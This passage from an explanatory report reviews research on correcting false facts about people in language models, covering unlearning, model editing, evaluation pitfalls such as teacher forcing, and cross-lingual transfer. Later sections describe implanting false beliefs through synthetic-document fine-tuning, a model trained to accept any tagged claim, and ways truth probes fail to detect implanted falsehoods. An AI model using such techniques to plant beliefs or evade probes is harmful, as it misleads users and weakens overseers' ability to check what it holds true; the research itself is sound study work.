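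| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

All three methods would have scored similarly, between 88 and 94%, on a test that checked only for the old falsehood. But gradient ascent mostly replaced that falsehood with another.

The result for NPO is encouraging because it suggests that the false training had hidden the true facts without destroying them. But NPO can only restore facts the model already knew. It worked best on kinds of facts the original model knew well, such as citizenship, and mostly failed on causes of death and awards. The experiment also favoured unlearning by adjusting the same small set of added weights that had learned the falsehoods. A company that discovers an old error in a pretrained model would have no such set of weights to adjust.

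Rezaei and colleagues also tested a messier kind of corruption, replacing common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people. Nelson Mandela, for example, replaced everyone called John. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the methods raised it above 33%. This result is discouraging for people confused with a namesake across many web pages, because this experiment resembles their situation most closely.

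Other recent tests come closer to rectification in some ways. In TOFU, the model must forget everything about an author at once, whereas someone asking for a correction usually wants one statement removed and the rest left alone. *FAME* (2025) tests this narrower kind of removal with fictional actors in several languages, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tests it with 1,024 fictitious people, requiring the model to forget one fact about a person and keep another. RWKU uses 200 real people, though all are famous. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that supposedly forgotten knowledge can often be recovered. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), lists one test built from Wikipedia biographies, WPU, that checks whether a model fabricates answers after unlearning, which every test for rectification should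 do.

### When there is nothing to delete

Exact unlearning, as defined, can leave a confabulation in place. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate chats and got two different accounts, both with errors. If no training text contains such an error, $d_u$ is empty, and a model trained without $d_u$ is the original model. A company could therefore meet the definition for the murder story without changing its model.

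A developer can work around this by copying the story from the chatbot's answer into a forget set and applying NPO. This may well stop the model repeating that story, but the developer can no longer use a model "trained without it" as the standard, and the next answer may describe a different crime. Training the model to say "I don't know" about many obscure people would probably help more, and would also protect those who have never complained.

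When the training data does contain text about a person, deleting it can do harm. If three web pages give someone's correct date of birth and a developer makes the model unlearn all of them perfectly, the model will probably guess the date, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Deletion also doesn't stop the model from drawing conclusions about a person. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user types in someone's address and other details, and a model retrained without that person's data may still infer something about their health from what it learned about similar people.

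Such cases are one reason Bogen and colleagues separate removal from suppression. They regard most of what researchers call unlearning in language models as suppression, which is closer to training a model to be polite than to deleting anything. They discuss correction only in a footnote, where they suggest deleting the wrong data and retraining on the right data. This again assumes there is wrong data to delete.

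They don't dismiss suppression. In many cases they think it is what people care about, and they expect the law to require reasonable efforts rather than perfect results. They compare it to a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice had Google hide certain search results in Europe without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The comparison works for erasure. It fits rectification less well, because a search engine that hides a link shows a shorter list, while a language model that has lost a fact still writes an answer, and someone seeking rectification needs that answer to be accurate.

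In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), researchers taught language models false capital cities and then tried two remedies. Further training on text that did not mention the affected countries failed to remove the false answers. In one model, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers.

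### Editing and unlearning side by side

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo and colleagues also compared editing and unlearning directly. They used AlphaEdit for editing and a leading method called ReLearn for unlearning, on 13 models with between 1 and 123 billion weights. The facts came from biology, economics, history and physics, and ranged from broad concepts to specific details such as the year of a discovery. For each fact they trained on between 1 and 10,000 examples, then asked multiple-choice questions with four options. They also asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers, which failed in different ways:

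| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact persists | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change too | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18% | 10% |

Unlearning was gentler than editing, partly because it often had very little effect. On specific historical details, the category closest to a date of birth, Llama 3.3 70B chose the new answer 8% of the time after both one unlearning example and 1,000. Editing raised this to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on about 24 questions, so one more correct answer would add about four percentage points.

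Editing could seriously damage a model's general knowledge. Mistral Large answered about 82% of general-knowledge questions correctly after one editing example, but only 23 to 27%, about the rate expected from guessing, after ten examples about facts of medium breadth. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 81% throughout.

When the researchers updated five facts one after another, the effects of editing lasted better than those of unlearning. Accuracy on the first fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing, and from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning. Unlearning was much faster, taking about 1.5 hours for 10,000 examples on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours for editing.

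Because both methods had a replacement fact to install, the comparison is more useful for Schrems's date of birth than for the murder story.

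## Whether a correction carries over to other questions

If engineers corrected Schrems's date of birth in ChatGPT's model, people would still ask about it in ways the engineers had not foreseen. They might ask how old he is, write in German, or request a short biography. The measures researchers normally use to judge an edit cover only a small part of this range.

### The usual measures

Suppose a model gives a woman's date of birth as 4 March 1980, and engineers correct it to 9 October 1979.

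- Efficacy is whether the edit works on the edited question. The model should answer "When was she born?" with 9 October 1979.
- Generalization is whether it works on rewordings. "What is her date of birth?" should get the same answer.
- Locality, or specificity, is whether unrelated answers stay the same. The model should give her brother's date of birth exactly as it did before.

Researchers score efficacy in two ways. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) require the new answer to be the model's most probable one. Meng and colleagues used a weaker test for ROME, in which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change a woman's birth date from 4 March 1980 to 9 October 1979. If the edited model gives the new date a probability of 2%, the old date 1%, and 1 January 1980 30%, the edit passes the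 weaker test even though the model is most likely to answer 1 January 1980.

Most published scores come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Editing researchers adapted zsRE, a set of factual questions with rewordings, from a 2017 reading-comprehension dataset. CounterFact is ROME's test set of true facts to replace with false ones. In a review of the field, Yao, Chen and colleagues note that both datasets consist mainly of simple, direct questions about the edited fact, and that even the generalization questions are mostly light paraphrases. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 37% on zsRE before any edit, which makes editing look more effective than it is.

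### When the model writes its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked how much of the reported success would remain in ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions drawn from three popular collections of factual questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly and used six methods to edit in the right answers. They made one edit at a time and restored the original model after each.

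On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the six methods had an average success rate of 96.8% under the usual test and 38.5% under a more realistic one. Both figures are for the same model and questions, so the difficulty of the new dataset can't explain the gap. Averaged over three models, success also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

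Unlike the usual test, the realistic test puts ordinary instructions before the question, has the model write its answer without help, and lets the model end the answer itself. It also uses another language model to judge whether the answer is correct, instead of counting how many tokens match.

The help in the usual test is called teacher forcing. After each token, the tester discards what the model wrote and supplies the correct token before asking for the next one. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". An edited model that writes freely answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. Under teacher forcing, the same model produces this:

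| Correct words supplied so far | Model's next word | Correct next word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | no |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

Three words out of five match, so a wrong answer scores 60%. A model that has learned to write "Gad" after "Toby" gets credit for that word even though it would never have produced "Toby" on its own.

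Teacher forcing also supplies the correct length of the answer, because the test ends with the last correct token. For some methods, this mattered more than the supplied words. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues had the models write freely but cut their answers off at the correct length. ROME then scored 78.3%, but only 55.6% when the answers ran until the model stopped. With a bare question and no instructions, the score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which is harmless. Another, edited to answer a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. If a chatbot gave a person's correct date of birth and then added an invented detail, that person would have a new reason to complain.

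A company would have to make many corrections to the same model, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits one after another. The table gives success rates on QAEdit for the Llama 2 model. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
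| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The average across the three models was about 10% after 1,000 edits. Fine-tuning lasted best on this model but fell to 22.9% on Llama 3. MEMIT did better when it inserted all the corrections at once, as its designers intended, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30% for 1,000 edits.

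These tests did not include AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, which are designed for long series of edits. Yao and colleagues report that AlphaEdit scored 91.13% on paraphrases after successive edits to Llama 3 8B. But they also say, without giving a figure, that the edited model's output in practice is still unsatisfactory.

### Errors that models really make

Huang and colleagues collected real errors in a dataset called HalluEditBench. For each corrected fact, GPT-4o wrote reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice, and reversed questions, as well as questions needing up to six steps of reasoning.

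Before editing, the models answered some of these variants correctly despite getting the original question wrong. So a person who finds a false statement about themselves might already get the truth by wording the question differently. Editing did little to increase the number of variants answered correctly, and sometimes reduced it. GRACE corrected more of the original errors than almost any other method, but models edited with it did worse on the variants than unedited models. Most edited models also did worse than before on questions that take two or more steps. Only putting the correct fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights, clearly helped with the variants.

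Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models could use corrections in medicine. Their benchmark, MedEditBench, uses questions that a model answered wrongly from two medical exam datasets. After each edit, they asked the original question again, then asked about a new clinical case that required the same knowledge. Nearly all the editing methods corrected fewer than half of the original errors. After edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 43.9% of the original questions from one exam and 31.2% of the new cases. That exam's questions have four options, so a model that dropped its old wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would get 33%.

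They then gave the model the question, the right answer and a textbook passage, had it write out the reasoning that led to the answer, and used this reasoning as the new target of the edit. Average performance improved by 6.3 to 11.3%, depending on the model. Using the textbook passage itself as the target worked less well. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that varied documents worked better than paraphrases for fine-tuning. But unlike a medical answer, a date of birth doesn't follow from principles that a model can spell out. The nearest equivalent would be a text about the date's consequences, such as which school year the person was in.

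### Biographies and other long answers

When the man in Norway asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered in several sentences. A test that checks only the first few words after a prompt would miss most of that answer. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tested edited models on longer texts and found that scores on short answers had very little relationship to scores on long ones. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT kept the edited fact consistent within a limited scope, but their texts drifted away from the facts more than texts from models edited with other methods.

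Newer methods edit whole passages instead of single facts made up of a subject, relation and object. AnyEdit, from 2025, divides the passage into pieces of fixed length. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) divides it where the text becomes hard for the model to predict, which tends to be where a new idea starts, and reports better results on mathematical reasoning, code and narrative. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step about edited facts and reports over 80% accuracy on facts in free text, 5 to 15 points more than earlier methods.

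Such scores are hard to interpret for a person's biography. Datta and colleagues, for example, assess edits of this kind partly by how many words and phrases the output shares with the target text. A biography that said "convicted" where the target said "acquitted" would still share nearly all of them.

### Reversed questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether an edit also works backwards. They changed the statement that Paris is the capital of France to say that it is the capital of England, and then asked for the capital of England. The edited model should answer "Paris". They used only cases where the model had known the original answer to the reversed question, in this case London. The study dates from 2023, but they have since added newer models and methods. On Llama 3 8B it gave these results:

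| Method | Edited question | Reversed question | Reversed, as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| New fact in the prompt | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

Most of the edits did not raise the probability of the desired answer to the reversed question, and the old answer stayed about as probable as before. This is unsurprising for ROME and its successors, because they compute the key from the subject's name, and the reversed question contains a different name. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an editing method that builds keys from both ends of a statement. The method is for diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words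 anywhere in a text, but other researchers have found that these models still have trouble with reversed questions.

This failure may do little harm when the false belief is about a birthday. "Who was born on 9 October 1979?" has thousands of correct answers, and nobody would expect a chatbot to name one particular woman. (Xu and colleagues use only the yes-or-no form for relations like this.) The failure matters more when the false belief is an accusation. If someone asked which Norwegian father drowned his sons in a pond, a model corrected only on questions about the man could still name him. But if the model confabulated the story in response to his name, questions about the crime may never have led it to name him. Only a test could settle this, and a complaint based on one chat would not prompt anyone to run it.

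### Questions that take more than one step

After a correct edit, a model should also get the consequences right. If the woman was born in October 1979, she was ten when the Berlin Wall fell, and she is older than a friend born in January 1980.

Two datasets, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), made this problem widely known. MQuAKE contains questions that chain two to four facts, and RippleEdits covers logical consequences, combinations of facts, and other names for the same subject. Early results were poor. ROME did especially badly because the middle layer it edits may be too early or too late for the step that needs the new fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96% improvement, which implies a rise from about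 16% to about 32%.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the best explanation so far of what goes wrong. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model to answer that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often gives the old country's head of state or just "Japan". Shi tested models on 213 questions of this type from MQuAKE, which require the new fact as an intermediate step, and had the models answer immediately, without written reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B got 30% right after fine-tuning, compared with 54% on the same chains of questions using facts it had learned in pretraining.

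This happens because fine-tuning makes the model output "Japan" but hardly changes its activations at the end of the phrase "her country of citizenship". The second step, finding the head of state, uses these activations as if the phrase named a country. They were closer to those for the new country than to those for the old one in 23% of cases before the edit and 38% after fine-tuning. When Shi replaced them with the model's own activations for the new country, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28% to about 55%, so the second step already worked but was getting the wrong input.

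Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss that corrects this input:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h(d) - e(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h(d)$ is the activation at the end of a description such as "her country of citizenship", and $e(o)$ is the original model's activation at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the activations for the same descriptions of other people from changing. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71%, higher than the model's accuracy when using its own knowledge. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 78%.

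One of Shi's experiments resembles the case of private individuals because it uses fictional people, about whom a model has learned nothing. The experiment links each person to something real, such as the bridge where she works, and then asks the model which city the bridge where she works is in. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE. It answered only 67% correctly when the question named the bridge, so some of the remaining errors had nothing to do with the edit.

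This is encouraging, but none of Shi's benchmarks includes years of birth, and working out an age takes arithmetic as well as recall. Models that reason in writing should answer all these questions more easily, because they can write down the new fact and then reason from it. The ordinary fine-tuning result still matters for the football coach example, because a corrected model might keep using the old story in its reasoning.

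Corrections also still often fail to carry over to a fact's logical consequences or to other names for its subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested current methods on 839 edits from RippleEdits. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B got 99.2% of the edited facts right, but only 60.5% of their logical consequences and 62.6% of the questions that used another name for the subject. A new method, JNO, raised these last two to 72.1% and 73.3%. It identifies in advance which related facts should change and which should not, plans all the changes together, and rejects edits that look risky (3.7% of them).

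Even these figures overstate how well a correction carries over, because the researchers first generated a set of related facts for every edit and had each method edit those as well. AlphaEdit therefore missed about two fifths of the consequences even after being used to edit facts of that kind. To correct a date of birth, a company could similarly list the person's age, school years and star sign as separate corrections, and include the names people use for him, such as "the founder of noyb". It could not do this fully for a false claim that someone is a murderer, because nobody could list everything that follows from not being one.

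### Other languages

A correction made in one language may carry over only partly to questions in another. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) contains 1,010 edits about subjects important in Chinese culture, each in Chinese and English. The researchers applied 1,000 of them to Llama 3 8B using MEMIT. After edits in Chinese, the model scored 63.21% on the Chinese questions and 19.55% on the English ones. After edits in English, it scored 75.47% in English and 44.42% in Chinese.

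The second pair probably doesn't show partial transfer, because the scores count matching tokens and a wrong answer can earn some credit. Another method, PMET, seems to have changed the model very little, and the model scored about 19.5% in English and 42 to 43% in Chinese regardless of the language of the edits. An unedited model would probably score about the same, in which case the edits didn't carry over in either direction. Hu and colleagues were even able to give the same fact one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English, and the model then answered accordingly in each language, so one model could give two dates of birth for the same person.

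Corrections made in English carry over better to languages closer to English. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and tested it in four other languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. This is the weaker test of efficacy, so the share of correct answers in conversation would be lower.

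They trace much of the loss to the keys. For a ROME edit, the fraction of the change that reaches another language is

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

where $k_1$ is the subject's key in English and $k_2$ its key in the other language. This is the same calculation that gave a reworded question 0.8 of the full change in the two-number example. For German, $\alpha$ peaks at about 0.4, near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stays below 0.08 in every layer. Even a perfect match between the keys would not be enough, because the change that would produce the right answer in the second language points largely in a different direction from the one that works in English. Training the model to bring the languages closer together improved the keys considerably, but the transfer of edits only partly, and at some cost to the model's other abilities.

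Neither study included Norwegian. It would probably behave more like German than like Urdu, because it is related to English and uses the same alphabet. Earlier work cited by Verma and colleagues found that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) describes a method that trains models to apply an English edit in Chinese, with average scores 6.76% above the best earlier method. The simpler solution is to enter each correction in every language. When Hu and colleagues made the MEMIT edits in Chinese and English together, Llama 3 scored 63.21% in Chinese and 72.73% in English, almost as high as with separate edits. Correcting one date of birth in Norwegian and the European Union's 24 official languages would take 25 edits.

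## Whether the model holds the correction or only repeats it

Most tests of an edit ask the model a question and check the answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu and colleagues also showed the edited model its old answer next to the new one and had it choose between them.

### Old and new answers side by side

Gu and colleagues used three current methods to edit the right answers to 1,000 factual questions from zsRE into Llama 3 8B. For example, the unedited model answered "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, but the right answer is John Russell Hind. They tested the edited models in the usual ways, then offered the old and new answers as options. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer when asked openly but doesn't pick it from the two.

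| Share of questions (%) | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer, with teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Writes the new answer unaided | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Another model judges its answer correct | 34.0 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Picks the new answer when offered both | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| The same, after a passage supporting the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
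| The same, after a passage supporting a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| The same, after an irrelevant passage | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| The same, after a passage supporting the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

The diagnosis fits RLEdit and UltraEdit. After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer to 72.5% of the questions but picked it for only 41.9%. After UltraEdit, it picked the new answer for 37.3%, barely above the unedited model's score, which moved by two or three points when the instructions were reworded. The diagnosis doesn't fit AlphaEdit, whose edits worked about as well in both tests.

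Gu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each edited model gave to the two answers:

$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{new answer}) - \log p(\text{old answer})$$

RLEdit's average margin was 8.17. If the logarithm is natural, the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one, yet the model picked it less than half the time when given both as options. This is probably because RLEdit makes certain words more probable after a certain question, whereas choosing between two options requires the model to write a letter and relate both options to what it has learned about the subject. Shi similarly found that fine-tuning made a model write "Japan" without much changing how it represented the woman's country.

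The choice test is an imperfect measure of belief, though. The unedited model picked the right answer a third of the time, even though it had given a different one when asked an open-ended question, so some of its old answers were probably never stable. To select firm beliefs, Gu and colleagues had the model write a passage supporting its own answer, showed it the passage, and kept the question if it gave the same answer again. The answer "Aubert" passed this check even though the supporting passage described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. It is also unclear whether the shares in the lower half of the table cover all 1,000 questions.

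A passage of about 60 words supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's score with the same passage. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing weakens the old answer without firmly establishing the new one, so the model follows whatever it reads. But they had told the model to use the passage as well as its own knowledge, and the unedited model also followed passages readily. When the passage supported the right answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any edited model did without a passage.

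A corrected chatbot that searches the web and finds an old article with the wrong date of birth might therefore repeat the wrong date.

### Twenty-four implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour. They define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and they check whether the model applies and defends the claim and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility.

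| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | The Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific Ocean |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the training data ended | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Events after the training data ended | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

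The researchers compared prompting, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning on synthetic documents as ways of implanting each claim. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that the model reads before the user's question), and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split a several-paragraph account of the claim into single-sentence edits. A judge model then decided whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

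Three tests measured whether the model would apply the claim without being asked about it. In the first, the model did practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F. In the second, it answered questions about the claim's consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. In the third, it made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from several assumptions.

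Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, but neither got models to act reliably on egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One implanted claim was that a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi had discovered that traders unconsciously prefer prices in Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the document-trained model recommended them and cited Marconi. The model edited with AlphaEdit discussed the options without mentioning her. Beliefs implanted through document training also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

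The question about the finance degree resembles the one about whether the man in Norway would make a good football coach. In both, a claim can shape the advice even when the user's question does not mention it. Document training therefore seems the method most likely to produce a correction that affects reasoning, although Slocum and colleagues tested only the influence of a new claim and did not check whether the old one still had any.

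AlphaEdit's poor showing is compatible with its good results in the choice test because the two tests used different kinds of edits. AlphaEdit was designed for short answers to single questions, such as a birth date, and Gu and colleagues tested it on short answers. Slocum and colleagues gave it stories with many parts, such as the one about Roman concrete, and found that it often implanted one detail and missed the rest. Making more edits per claim didn't help. A long sentence also makes the key that AlphaEdit computes less distinct.

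### Under challenge

To find out whether models would defend the claims, Slocum and colleagues challenged them in three ways.

- They told the model that its recent fine-tuning had taught it something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- They showed it a text that assumed the claim and asked it to find the error.
- They had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

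Models given a false claim in their prompt often abandoned it when challenged. One model's instructions said that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. Once the researchers told it to doubt its training, it correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The model edited with AlphaEdit also answered correctly. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48%, and in the debate it defended this result with more invented details. Across the 24 claims, beliefs learned from documents weakened only slightly when models were told to doubt their training, and most of the less extreme claims also survived the critique and the debate.

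Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and then settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers don't train reasoning models to question what they have learned. A stronger model with such training might do better.

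When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models gave up the false claim much more often. But when the search returned the false account to the unedited model, it accepted many claims that it would otherwise have rejected. If a model changes its answer to match a document in the prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that its belief is shallow, because such documents can also override knowledge from pretraining. For the same reason, AlphaEdit's drop to 5.9% is weaker evidence against the method than it appears.

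### Why implausible claims stay brittle

The egregious claims did worst on nearly every test. A model trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

The synthetic documents change how the model treats one claim and leave most of its other knowledge in place. Much of that knowledge bears on gravity, including the orbits of the planets and every physics exercise in the training text, but little of it bears on whether a golfer turned down a contract. The model draws on the new documents when asked directly about the law of gravity, while a request to find the mistake encourages it to compare the claim with the rest of its knowledge.

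Training on more distinct documents makes the model express a false belief more often, which fits this explanation. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. A model trained on 40,000 different documents expressed this belief in about 80% of its answers to open questions. When the model trained for just as long on 2,000 repeated documents, it did so in 50%.

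Plausibility here means plausibility to the model. If thousands of web pages repeat a false date of birth, the model may find the true date implausible, and a correction could be brittle in the same way. A date the model made up, without such support, may be easier to replace.

### Belief or role-play

A model could also pass many of these tests by playing the part of someone who believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that existing measures cannot distinguish this from belief. It discusses an earlier set of tests that used a model with the false claim in its system prompt as a comparison. The essay objects that a line in a prompt doesn't make a model believe anything in the sense that matters, so a test that the prompted model passes must be measuring something other than belief.

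Slocum and colleagues partly answer this question. They told a model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the model trained on documents. The essay also considers testing with harmful beliefs, on the theory that models will refuse to role-play them, but concedes that models sometimes role-play them anyway.

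In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had almost no effect on their belief in other claims, even though the models identified the documents as unreliable when asked. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that a claim was true, it did not hold the claim once those instructions were removed. They suggest that the model had learned a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. An engineer who fine-tuned a chatbot to answer as if a new birth date were correct might likewise teach it a role that it later drops.

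### What a truth probe measures

Behaviour can mislead, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the activations. A truth probe takes the activation $h$ at the end of a statement and computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a single number. Training adjusts both until the probe separates a set of known true statements from known false ones. Geometrically, it finds a flat boundary with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. The probe is a separate program, and fitting it does not change the model.

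The researchers trained their probe on 200 statements, such as whether a name belonged to a company or a plant, using activations from layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They then applied it to the implanted claims and counted a success when the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

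Slocum and colleagues take such errors by a probe as a sign that the model really believes the claim. The prompted models are a good reason for caution, since the probe also classed their claims as true, yet these models dropped many of the claims as soon as someone challenged them. Perhaps the probe detects what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which may differ from what it would say in another. The probe's results also depended on the format. On ordinary chat exchanges, it classed many of the false claims as true even in the unedited model.

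Training a model on false claims may make probes less reliable. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a linear boundary separates true statements from false ones less cleanly after such training, so a probe fitted before an edit may give misleading results afterward. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also require the model to use that information in producing its output.

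Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights, then trained new probes to tell true from false across these 40 claims and 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These adversarial probes detected most of the false claims. But when the claims were implanted by document training, the probes missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before.

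Such a probe may pick out a claim that the model believes, because the probe may be responding to traces of the training. The 20 implanted true claims are included to prevent this, since a probe that only detected synthetic training would misclassify them. When Slocum and colleagues left out these true claims, the probes picked out more of the claims about past events, so the documents evidently leave a trace.

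They also broke the adversarial probe down into components with recognisable themes. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false statements, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words that suggest something normal or conventional. The synthetic documents repeatedly presented their claims as unexpected, so they used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have learned to detect "surprising" instead of "false". A correction presented as a surprising discovery could trigger the probe too, even if the model fully accepted it.

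### The Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger used another way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers developed. A probe gives one number for truth. The lens lists the words towards which an activation is pushing the model's output, including words that the model never writes. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{word scores} = W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

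The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the model's final activation. The rest of the formula is the model's last step, which rescales that activation and turns it into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the matrices once, on general text, and then measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were represented in the middle layers while Qwen3 8B answered.

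These words came up more strongly than usual when the unedited model had a false fact in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on documents about one false fact reacted the same way to other false facts, but not to the one it was trained on. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept any fact in a special tag showed almost no such reaction to tagged falsehoods and processed them much like true statements.

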